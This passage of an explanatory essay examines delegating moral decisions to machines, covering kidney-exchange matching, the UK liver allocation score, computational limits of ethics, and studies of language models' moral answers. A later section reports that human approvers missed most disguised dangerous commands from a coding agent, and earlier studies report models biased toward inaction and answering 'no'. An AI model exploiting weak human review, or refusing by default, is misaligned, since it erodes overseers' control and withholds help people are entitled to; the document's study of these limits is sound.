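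In practice, software can prove that a solution is the best without examining every combination. Abraham, Blum and Sandholm's program first allows fractions of a cycle, such as a half or a third, which makes the problem much easier. For example, suppose three pairs can each swap with either of the others, and cycles are limited to two pairs. Using half of each swap would give three transplants on paper, although only two are possible. The program takes three as an upper bound, then tries the problem again with one particular swap included and once more with it excluded. It abandons any line of search whose upper bound is no better than a solution it already has.

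If the program runs out of time first, the staff can see what they might be missing from the gap between its best solution and the upper limit. Eurasia Review urges buyers of routing software to demand this figure. It matters more in a kidney exchange, where a gap of two means two more patients might have received transplants.

### Asking the public who should come first

Freedman and colleagues wanted to replace the arbitrary choice between tied solutions with one that reflects what people think is right. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

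They first asked 100 people to name four patient characteristics that a kidney allocation policy should consider and four that it should ignore. Age received 80 mentions in favor and 10 against, perhaps partly because the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behavior, such as diet and drug use, received 53 and 5, and other aspects of general health received 44 and 9. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5, and the researchers kept only the top three.

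They gave each of these two possible descriptions, which makes eight possible patients. Another 289 people then chose who should get a single kidney in each of the 28 possible pairings, making 8,092 comparisons in total. The whole survey took them seven minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per choice.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Skin cancer | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94.0% | 1.000 |
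| 30 | 1 drink a month | In remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | In remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | In remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | In remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The scores in the last column come from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players in a tournament. It gives each profile *i* a positive score *pᵢ* and assumes that

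probability of choosing *i* over *j* = *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*).

With the scores in the table, the model predicts that a randomly chosen participant would prefer the first patient to the second with probability 1/(1 + 0.236), or 81%. The scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how much more they think that patient's transplant matters. For example, nearly everyone might choose to save the healthier of two patients while thinking that patient's transplant matters only slightly more.

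For this reason, and because nobody in the survey had compared one patient with two, Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*. It then solves the problem again, requiring at least *Q* transplants and maximizing the sum of the patients' scores. In the four-pair example, it would choose the three-way cycle whoever patient 4 was.

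They tested the program on a simulated exchange modeled on the American one. Pairs arrived and left each day, the program matched those it could, and each match had a 50% chance of going ahead, since many real ones fall through. In twenty simulations of five years each, the new and standard programs both matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard program matched every profile at about that rate, while the new one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one.

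Most of this difference was among pairs whose patient had type O blood or whose donor had type AB. These pairs are the hardest to match, because type O patcan take only type O kidneys and AB donors can give only to AB patients. All other pairs fared about the same under both programs. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type would still have a good chance of getting a kidney, but one with type O would have a much lower chance. The participants had said that age and drinking should matter, but nobody had asked them whether these should matter mainly for patients who are hard to match.

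The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 for the top profile down to 0.993 for the bottom. The results hardly changed, even though the original top score is about 360 times the bottom one, so only the order of the profiles mattered. But that order depends on the researchers' choice of model. They also fitted a second model, which weighs age, drinking and cancer separately, and it reverses three neighboring pairs of profiles, including second and third place. The percentages in the table support the order they used.

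Freedman and colleagues show that one can turn public opinion into a working rule, but they do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. For that, they would want medical advice, finer age categories than 30 and 70 years old, and a say for patients, donors and surgeons.

### Whether people have settled preferences

The survey asked each person once and made them choose, which assumes people have stable preferences about every pair of patients. Later work by several of the same researchers casts doubt on this. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked participants the same questions about kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers roughly 10% to 18% of the time. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Vijay Keswani and colleagues questioned more than 400 people in three to five sessions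 and found that answers changed between 6% and 20% of the time. Simple models predicted a person's choices less accurately when that person's answers were unstable, and the models became less accurate over time.

Random changes of mind probably wouldn't have altered the ranking in the table. Each profile appeared in 2,023 comparisons and the closest two are seven percentage points apart, so most careless answers would cancel out. But if people would have good reason to rank the patients differently after a week's thought or a talk with a transplant doctor, a larger sample of 15-second answers would measure their initial opinions more precisely without correcting the ranking.

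People may also have no preference to report. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people about their decisions on who should get a kidney. Some lacked confidence in their choices, sometimes because they wanted more information about the patients, and some changed their minds. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), by John Dickerson and colleagues, reports that people sometimes decline to choose when offered an alternative such as a coin toss, whereas language models rarely do.

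Freedman and colleagues did not let their participants decline to choose. Someone who believed that age should never count still had to pick either the 30-year-old or the 70-year-old when the two were otherwise alike, and the model recorded the choice as a preference. An exchange could easily respect indecision by giving the two patients equal scores and breaking the tie at random. This would be fairer than choosing by their order in a database, though the patient who lost might not see a difference.

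### Separating values from search

Conitzer's case for automation in kidney exchange depends on the claim that people cannot do the moral part themselves and leave the search to the computer. If they could, a committee would make the moral decision and the computer would only search for the exchanges that best fit it.

The number of possible solutions does not establish the claim. Suppose a pool contains thirty separate groups, and in each group one pair can swap with either of two others but not both. There are 2³⁰ best matchings, or about a billion, all with the same number of transplants. A committee can choose among them without looking through them all, which would be impossible. A rule that the younger patient comes first would settle each of the thirty ties separately and leave one matching, as long as no two rivals are exactly the same age. The committee makes the moral decision when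 it chooses the rule, before seeing any of the matchings. The experiment with evenly spaced scores suggests that many ties in a realistic pool are nearly as simple.

Conitzer's argument is stronger where priorities compete with the number of transplants. Freedman observes that many people would rather save 99 otherwise healthy children than 100 elderly and sick adults. To follow this preference, a program needs a value for how much more a child counts. If an adult counts as 1 and a child as *w*, it saves the children only if 99*w* is more than 100, so *w* has to be above about 1.0101. At 1.01 it saves the adults, and at 1.02 the children. Hardly anyone has an opinion about the second decimal place of *w*, but many people can judge the outcomes it leads to. They need the computer to find out which outcomes are possible.

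Choices can also interact when the number of transplants stays the same. Suppose one matching saves a patient with the top profile in the table and one with the bottom profile, while another saves two patients with the second profile. The first matching has the higher total under the original scores, 1.003 to 0.472, but the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced scores, 1.998 to 1.993. Both sets of scores rank the eight profiles in the same order, so a committee that had agreed only on the order would not have decided this case. Such conflicts must have been rare in the simulations or have largely canceled out, but a smaller pool or a longer list of characteristics might produce more of them.

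Some values concern the whole matching rather than any one patient. A committee may want patients of every blood type to have similar chances, or want to save a type O donor for a patient who is likely to arrive next month. Nobody can tell whether a particular swap serves such an aim without knowing what else the exchange will do. Freedman and colleagues discovered the effect on patients with type O blood only by running the simulations. This is good evidence for their view that the people who build the software should help set the weights, since otherwise the people choosing a rule may not know what effects it will have.

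None of this requires the machine to supply the values. It could show the committee the best matching with 100 transplants, the best with 99 and so on, along with how many children each would save. The committee could then pick one, or change its rule and run the program again. Matching runs are months apart, so there is time for this. The approach works well with two or three aims. With six, each at ten possible levels, the committee could face more than 50,000 matchings, where choosing any one over another would mean doing worse on at least one aim. It would then have to go back to writing rules for cases it has never seen.

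Conitzer's claim is therefore too strong for simple ties. It is about right for trade-offs, if it means that people cannot set their values well *before* any search. Computational complexity is an excellent reason to delegate the search, but it justifies delegating the choice between patients only to the extent that people have decided on a rule and seen its results.

### A flawed score for livers

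A system can treat patients questionably even when the search is trivial. Since 2018 the United Kingdom has offered livers from donors who died of brain injuries to adult patients throughout the country under its National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS). When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer. Finding the highest score takes very little computation, but predicting how long people will live is hard.

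The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the NHS considered giving livers to the sickest patients, to those likely to live longest after a transplant, or to those who would gain the most from one. It chose the last aim. The program estimates each patient's chance of being alive in five years with and without the transplant, and the difference measures the benefit. People made the moral decision about who should get priority openly and in advance, and left the program to apply it.

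Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplants did not worsen. The fall was consistent with the scheme's aims, but a comparison over time can't show how much of it was due to the score.

But a five-year limit can work against the young. Suppose a 30-year-old has a 60% chance of living five years without a transplant and 95% with one, while a 65-year-old has 35% and 80%. The older patient gains 45 percentage points and the younger one 35, so the liver goes to the older patient. If the younger one would have lived another forty years with it, the calculation ignores the last thirty-five. The limit is defensible because predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach, and the 65-year-old is in more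 immediate danger. Yet few people who endorsed "the most benefit" would have realized that they were also endorsing a limit that can favor older patients in this way.

Patients noticed the effect. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. Its *Response to the NLOS Review* says these patients commonly report longer waits than others and describe the time as "years lost". An official review of the scheme linked their disadvantage to the way the score weighted age. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) recommends that independent experts check the calculation and that officials share it in a form patients can understand.

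Officials had already adjusted the formula twice. NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* records that they updated its estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion in a monitoring committee, they set the factor for whether a patient without cancer was in hospital to zero, although it had been statistically significant. People can overrule such a formula when they understand what it does, but officials took much longer to deal with age.

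The review recommended that the revised scheme should not use age. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* in December that the review was complete and would move to implementation, and statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant have examined the recommendations' likely effects. They have good reason to check, because kidney function and other test results vary with age, so a formula without age can still treat old and young patients differently. Removing age also would not by itself give a young patient any credit for the years after the fifth.

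## Whether the machine can do what people cannot

Speed, magnitude and computational complexity all describe people's limits, so the premise that a machine can do what people cannot needs separate evidence. A machine might fail because the decision takes more computation than any computer can do in the time available, or it might finish in time but choose badly.

### How much computation ethics requires

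Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, asks how much computation a machine would need to follow the main ethical theories perfectly. The paper's first example is choosing the best salad at a salad bar. If you could judge each ingredient separately, ten more ingredients would mean ten more judgments. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and still be horrible together, so you have to consider combinations. Thirty ingredients make 2³⁰ − 1 salads, or about 1.07 billion. At one salad a second, imagining them all would take 34 years.

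A computer that checked a billion salads a second would take 13 days to check every combination of 50 ingredients and about 37 years for 60. The preprint mistakenly gives the last figure as 37 billion years, which would require about 90 ingredients. The error matters because a thousand machines could share 37 years of work and finish in two weeks. Exponential growth eventually makes a problem too large for any computer, but many moral decisions involve too few options for that to happen.

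Consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best results, leads to the same kind of problem. Stenseke first gives the machine an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly reveals how good the outcome of any plan would be. Choosing a single action is then easy. But actions can change one another's effects, and their order can matter too, since an anesthetic does little good after the operation.

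| Available actions | Plans with one action | Plans with any combination | Any combination, in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | 6.6 billion billion |

A computer that could query the oracle a billion times a second would take a hundredth of a second to handle ten actions, in any order, and about 210 years to handle twenty.

Real machines have no oracle and must predict consequences themselves. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which events make which others more or less likely. Calculating exact probabilities in such a network is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them with guaranteed accuracy. The calculation is easy if the events form a chain, each depending only on the one before. A designer can therefore make the machine fast by assuming that events depend on each other in simple ways,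 but its predictions may be wrong where the real dependencies are more complicated.

Stenseke thinks following rules takes more computation than it appears to, even though a rule such as "never lie" requires no forecast. A good rule is quick to apply largely because people have already done the work of finding it. Somebody also has to decide which rule applies and what words such as "harm" mean, which is much of what courts do in legal systems. Under some theories, the machine must also work out how other people would respond if everyone acted in the same way. If it reasons about duties in formal logic, it may face problems that are at least as hard as those in NP and probably harder. Restricted logics can be fast, but they can't express as much.

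Virtue ethics, which emphasizes good character and the practical wisdom that comes with experience, moves the work to training. Suppose that one of *H* candidate rules classifies every case correctly, and that a machine looks for a rule that fits all its training examples. A standard result in learning theory is that

*n* = (1/*e*) × ln(*H*/*d*)

examples are enough to keep the rule's error rate below *e*, except with probability *d*. For a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, that comes to about 1,700 examples, far fewer than the 8,092 comparisons in the kidney survey.

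So the number of examples need not be the obstacle. But the formula assumes that people have labeled the examples correctly, that new cases resemble the old ones, and that the right rule is among the candidates. Even then, finding that rule may take too much computation. No learning method succeeds in every possible world, so each must start from assumptions about ours. Stenseke concludes that the main difficulty for moral learning is justifying those assumptions.

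Stenseke firmly concludes from this that perfect moral machines are impossible. The conclusion depends in part on the unproved conjecture that P does not equal NP. It also concerns machines that must find the best answer to every problem of a given kind, including the hardest. Kidney exchange is NP-hard too, but software solves it for the pools of patients and donors that hospitals have in practice.

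### A good answer in time

A machine that cannot always find the best answer can still be useful, and searching for the best answer can even do harm. For example, one second after a train crash, a dispatch program might have an ambulance plan that would save eight of ten victims. After ten minutes it would find the best plan, which would have saved nine if it had been available at the start. If two of those nine die during the search, the best plan saves only seven. The program should stop searching once the likely improvement is smaller than the likely harm from further delay.

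To apply that rule, somebody has to decide how much a delay matters and to whom. Stenseke points out that such trade-offs between performance and efficiency may themselves need moral justification. They also differ from task to task, since a car in fast traffic cannot wait for a better answer as a classroom robot can. Stenseke therefore doubts that any general benchmark could measure a machine's moral competence, but thinks tests for particular tasks are possible.

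People face the same combinations and calculate much more slowly. They rely on habit, rules of thumb and advice, and they stop when an answer seems good enough. The argument from human limits requires only that the machine do better than the person who would otherwise decide. In an emergency, software that is far from perfect can still do better than an occupant who has been reading a newspaper.

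This reply is correct, but then it matters which human decisions the machine is compared with. Almost any program could match the insurer's doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. If such rushed decisions set the standard, an organization could justify automation by first making its human decisions worse.

### Machines that might never finish deciding

A more radical objection is that a machine might never reach a decision. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so it cannot exist.

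*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) applies this "halting problem" to machines that learn their moral principles from data. In its main example, a military drone has set course for enemy aircraft at a base when civilians gather beside the target. The drone must reconsider while staying consistent with its commitments to destroy military targets, minimize collateral damage and respect international law. If its calculation never ends, the strike goes ahead without the drone having decided that it should. No "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee in advance that the drone will always reach a decision. In Passamonti's view, such a drone is not a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances.

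The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Turing proved that no checker can tell for *every* program whether it will stop, but engineers need a guarantee only for the one they have built. This is easy to see for a program that counts to a thousand. An ordinary neural network is nearly as easy to check, because it performs a fixed list of multiplications and additions for each input, and a language model stops when it reaches a limit on the length of its answer. Passamonti emphasizes that nobody can understand what such systems have learned, but this makes it hard to predict their decisions, not to know whether they will finish.

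Engineers can also give any program a time limit. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) recommends building AI systems that always halt. Engineers could then in principle check other properties of these systems, though not necessarily in a practical amount of time. The paper suggests a limit of around 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take 38 million years at a billion steps a second. A drone would need a much shorter limit, such as half a second on a separate timer.

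The machine needs a default action for when time runs out. In Passamonti's example the default is to strike, and this causes the harm. If the designers had made the drone turn away unless it confirmed the attack within half a second, it would have spared the civilians even if its calculation never finished. Not every task has such a safe default, as the Cruise crash showed. Choosing the default is therefore itself a moral decision, but people can make it in advance.

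Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always decide, but people run out of time too, as the slowest drivers in the takeover experiments did. A machine can also fail to decide in time without being stuck in an endless loop. In experiments that the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues published in 2014, a small robot tried to keep other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. It could reliably save one, but when two were in danger, it spent so long switching between them that in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither. A rule to stay with the first choice would have helped, and Turing's proof does not prevent a designer from adding one.

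Some theoretical difficulties remain even with a time limit. *A Turing test for free will* (2013) shows that any general method for predicting what a decision maker will choose within a given time must sometimes take longer than that time. An inspector therefore can't count on a shortcut that reveals a machine's choice faster than the machine makes it. But an inspector who has a week can run the machine on thousands of test cases. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result about systems that never give a wrong answer. For some programs, a person could give a short proof that the program will not stop within a certain time, while the system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly that long. In a moral decision, "don't know" can be useful because it can trigger the default or a call to a person.

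Rice's theorem, a generalization of Turing's result, seems to rule out even checking whether a machine is moral. It implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's answers have some particular property, such as never recommending murder. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether we can determine that a machine is moral. One limit is that the theorem covers only what a program computes, not how quickly. Two programs may give identical answers, one in a second and the other in a century, but only the first is useful in an emergency. Like Turing's proof, the theorem also allows designers to build machines simple enough to check.

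### What "better" means

Even a machine that finishes in time has to choose well, which is hard to check without an agreed framework for ethics. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer et al., 2017) contrasts ethics with decision theory and game theory, which are so general that a better algorithm for planning under uncertainty is immediately useful in many applications. In ethics, a developer may have to write special rules for every application, and success in allocating kidneys is little evidence that a similar approach will work for self-driving cars.

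One response is to have the machine learn from people's judgments. In lecture slides, Conitzer (2023) notes that this will at best reproduce current human morality, but that the result might still be better than any individual because voting removes individual errors. For instance, if 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice makes each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Conitzer also raises the unsolved question of whose judgments should count.

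Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that calling a machine's moral decisions "better" presupposes a known standard. A machine's consistency, they observe, is a benefit only if people already know that what it consistently does is right. It is clear whether a chess program has won, but not whether a car does the right thing when it drives off a cliff, killing its own passenger, to save five people in another car. If a machine did discover moral truths that people had missed, we would have to accept them on trust.

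Formosa and Ryan reply that disagreement doesn't stop people from making moral decisions, and that agreement is wider than the famous dilemmas suggest. Killing for fun is wrong on every plausible theory, and doctors and soldiers already work under widely accepted principles. They also deny that "better" requires objective moral truths. In their crash example, the software is better than an instinctive driver simply because it takes moral considerations into account.

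That standard covers only how to decide, so it isn't enough. A car that carefully weighed every consideration and then always protected its owner would meet it, yet many people would prefer the driver's instinct. Formosa and Ryan also need at least some agreement about which considerations should count.

Several contributors to Poulsen and colleagues try to supply it. Alejandro Rosas thinks that human rights and democratic law already provide a minimum that machines should share with us, and doubts that many skeptics would give these up. Machines could also be free of the selfishness and favoritism that lead people to break rules they accept. Susan and Michael Anderson would teach a machine from cases on which ethicists agree, and would not let it act alone where they disagree. Erica Neely expects machines to be about as good as people at moral thinking, though they may be able to consider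 more factors at once. She thinks it is unreasonable to make machines wait for a certainty that people have never had.

The Andersons' rule is the safest of these but is difficult to apply, because one job can include both cases ethicists agree on and cases they don't. Ethicists agree that a car should brake for a child, but disagree about whom it should hit when it cannot stop. Strictly applied, the rule would keep driverless cars off the road, even ones that injure far fewer people than human drivers do.

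Winfield calls it a fallacy that robots can resolve ethical dilemmas better than people, and he is not persuaded that even a conscious machine would reason better. He was writing before chatbots could discuss a dilemma fluently, so his description of the best machines as "minimally ethical" is out of date. But his warning about tampering still holds. He and a colleague turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one by changing less than a line of its code.

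The objection about standards loses much of its force once we compare particular results. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers injure 10 pedestrians and 10 passengers. Software that injures 6 and 8 is better on any view that counts injuries as bad, however it weighs the two groups, so nobody has to settle the weights first. Now suppose that the software injures 12 pedestrians and 3 passengers. If a pedestrian counts *w* times as much as a passenger, it is better only if

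12*w* + 3 < 10*w* + 10,

which means that *w* must be below 3.5. Someone who counts everyone equally should prefer the software, and so should someone who counts pedestrians double. We can therefore call a machine better without knowing the true standard, provided that it does better on every standard we consider reasonable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right about the cases where reasonable standards conflict, or where there is no result to count.

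### How language models answer moral questions

Researchers can examine such cases with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because these models will answer almost any moral question. Most experiments compare the models' answers with people's.

The largest comparison concerns driverless cars. The Moral Machine, an online survey, had collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world on whom such a car should spare. In a 2025 paper in *PLOS ONE*, Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto put similar dilemmas to 52 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Commercial models, and open models with more than 10 billion parameters, came fairly close to people's preferences, although many put too much weight on particular principles.

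Close agreement with the public is a questionable achievement. People who took the survey tended to spare the young over the old, but the German rules forbid a car to distinguish between people by age, so a model that perfectly matched the public would be unlawful in a German driverless car.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* found that, when allocating kidneys, several prominent models prioritized patients very differently from people and rarely chose to toss a coin. A little extra training on human answers often made the models more consistent and more willing to express indecision. This result is encouraging for a hospital that knows which answers it wants, but such training can only reproduce the judgments that people supply.

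Everyday conflicts produce less agreement, even among models. In 2025, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen reported giving seven models, including GPT-4 and several much smaller ones, more than 10,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each model usually repeated its verdict when asked again, but the models often disagreed with one another and with the forum's users. Consistency is therefore poor evidence of good judgment, since models that contradict one another can each be consistent.

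In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 Americans to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The ratings measure how the advice struck readers, but a fluent and tactful answer can earn a high rating even if it is wrong, and the participants did not have to live with the consequences of following the advice.

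### Wording and the bias toward inaction

The most worrying evidence comes from asking models the same question in different ways. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported four studies in *PNAS* in 2025, using GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The first compared the models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also favored doing nothing more strongly than the participants did when following a rule conflicted with achieving better overall consequences.

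A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", a bias the people did not show. Such a model might advise an employee against reporting a colleague, but also advise against keeping quiet if the employee asks about that instead. Both biases appeared again in a third study, which compared the models with 491 people on everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The fourth compared versions of a model before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot, and suggested that this training was the likely cause.

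Reversing advice when a question is phrased with "not" is a more serious bias than favoring inaction. Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a model that favors inaction more than the public does may reflect a stronger version of that view. But no moral theory makes the right action depend on whether the question contains the word "not", so a model that reverses its advice for that reason fails by any reasonable standard.

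In a 2025 paper in *Royal Society Open Science*, Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg re-examined earlier tests of language models' moral judgments. They found that even replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers, and concluded that previous claims about the models' moral preferences did not hold up. This casts some doubt on all experiments that ask each question in only one form, including those with results that favor the models.

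An organization can easily guard against such reversals. It can put every case to the model in both forms, switch the order and labels of the options, and send the case to a person if the answers conflict. If 8% of cases produced a conflict, a welfare office with 10,000 cases would have 800 for its staff to decide, which may be manageable. A car with a fifth of a second to decide could not consult anyone and would need a default. The check also misses any bias that stays the same in every wording, such as a preference for doing nothing.

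### Testing reasons as well as answers

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason and fail when circumstances change. MoReBench, a test that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, therefore examines the model's reasoning. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria from experts in moral philosophy, such as whether a response identifies the people affected or weighs a particular trade-off. In some scenarios the model advises a person, and in others it acts on its own. Models met over 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes, but less than half of those about reasoning logically from the considerations to a conclusion.

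The test can't fully separate reasoning from writing about reasoning, because a model, like a person, may list the right considerations after settling on an answer for other reasons. The experts' criteria are also a standard, though a more detailed one than a majority vote.

Julia Haas and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed a broader testing program in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. To tell the two apart, they recommend testing models on cases that are unlikely to have appeared in training and that look misleadingly like familiar ones. In one example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case may raise real concerns, but a model that condemns it as incest is responding to a superficial resemblance. They also recommend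 varying both details that ought to matter and details that ought not to, to check that the answer changes only with the first kind.

Their proposal also deals with moral disagreement between societies. A model that people use worldwide may need to recognize several acceptable answers, or to give different ones in different places. This is sensible for advice but less helpful for a system that acts alone, because it has to settle on one answer, such as whether a patient gets a kidney.

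### Whether newer models do better

Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced, and none of the experiments tested a model released in 2026. Newer models may not have the same faults. Chatbot training probably caused the bias toward "no", and developers can change that training.

We also cannot assume that general progress has removed them. Ahmad and Takemoto found that larger open models came closer to human preferences, but updates to a model did not consistently bring it closer. Chiu and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well it did on moral reasoning. In another 2025 study, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as honesty and kindness, and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The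 models' responses diverged significantly in over 70,000 cases, even though these models were among the most capable of their time.

An organization that wants to delegate a decision can run such tests on the exact model it plans to use, with cases from its own work. A hospital would learn more from a few hundred past cases that its doctors agreed on, each worded in several ways, than from a published score for an older model. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, because an update that improves the model's medical knowledge may also change which patient it puts first.

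## What human oversight is lost and what can be kept

People can oversee a delegated decision before, during and after it is made. Beforehand, they can set the system's rules and limits, list the cases it must pass to a person, and test it, as when a hospital runs a model on old cases before putting it into use. During the decision, they can approve, stop or change what the system does. Afterwards, they can review the result, hear appeals and repair some of the harm. Politicians who call for a human in the loop usually mean oversight during the decision, which speed removes. Magnitude and computational complexity remove other kinds of oversight, but some remains in every case.

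### What each reason for delegating removes

| Reason | What people can no longer do | What they can still do beforehand | What they can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Intervene during the decision | Set rules, limits and a default action; run simulations | Investigate each serious case and change the rules |
| Magnitude | Review every case | Set the policy; choose which cases go to a person | Check samples, compare groups, hear appeals |
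| Computational complexity | Judge whether a better option existed | Choose the objective function; try it on past cases | Check that the result breaks no rule; compare it with a plan that people made |

Nobody can correct a self-driving car in the middle of a swerve, but serious crashes are rare enough for investigators to spend months on each one. Their findings protect other people later, but the first person injured by a bad rule was protected only by the rules and tests already in place.

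A company that shows 50 million advertisements can still have an employee stop any one of them, but somebody has to decide which ones to check. Appeals reveal only the errors that victims notice, and a woman who is never shown an advertisement for a well-paid job would not know to appeal. The company could find that problem by comparing how often it showed the advertisement to men and to women.

Computational complexity takes away less human oversight. A transplant committee can still reject the computer's plan, but it can't tell from the plan alone whether a better one exists. Comparing it with a plan made by hand helps only a little. If the computer finds 52 transplants and a human coordinator finds 47, the computer's plan is better on that count, but 53 might still be possible. An upper bound of 52 from the solver would rule that out, and a second program written by other people can check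 the bound.

The comparison is more useful for checking values. The coordinator's 47 patients might include a child who has waited four years and is not in the computer's plan. Either the coordinator departed from the agreed policy out of sympathy, or the objective function should include waiting time but doesn't. The committee can discuss which is true, a question it might never have raised if it had seen only the computer's plan.

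The value of reviewing a decision afterwards also depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes tasks by how easy the outcome is to verify and whether it is reversible. If a platform closes an account by mistake, a reviewer can have it restored. When a decision is irreversible, such as transplanting a donor's kidney, review can only help prevent the same mistake in later cases.

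People can also lose more than one kind of oversight at once. Software sells many online advertising slots in auctions that take about a tenth of a second and happen billions of times a day, so people can neither intervene in an auction nor review them all. They can still set the policy beforehand and learn what they can from samples, totals and complaints.

### How much a human check is worth

Losing a human check matters only to the extent that the check would have improved decisions. Let *e* be the share of cases the software gets wrong. A person watching it catches a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct decisions. Together they are wrong in

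*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

of all cases. The person helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. If the software is wrong 2% of the time and the person catches half of its errors, the person must wrongly overrule fewer than about 1% of its correct decisions. If the software's error rate falls to 0.2%, the limit falls to about 0.1%. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, so it undervalues a person who makes many small mistakes but stops a rare disaster.

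Automation bias lowers *c*, even among experts. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and about 45%. Experience helped, but accuracy still fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong, which is when a hospital most needs a radiologist's judgment.

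Repetition makes the problem worse. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself), had to approve each command before it ran. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports a 97% approval rate.

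That rate is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are safe and users are right to approve them. According to a summary on the blog of the company Hyrax, Anthropic also ran a test with disguised dangerous commands. Human testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 attempts (13.6%), while an automatic classifier caught 89%. People blocked roughly 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

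Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since customers use an agent more when it doesn't keep stopping to ask, but the gap between people and the classifier is large. If the two missed commands independently, having a person check commands as well would raise the share caught from 89% to only about 90.5%, and the person would have to answer every prompt.

The same users rejected 39% of the agent's *plans*, which outlined what it would do. Some users had probably changed their minds about what they wanted, but the contrast suggests that people think harder about one substantial question than about the fiftieth small one. Most programming commands have no moral content, but the insurance doctors who signed batches of denials faced the same monotony with patients' money at stake.

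### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail decisions show what human review is worth where it is still possible. American bail judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial, largely by predicting whether a defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released. The judge can see each defendant's file and makes the final decision.

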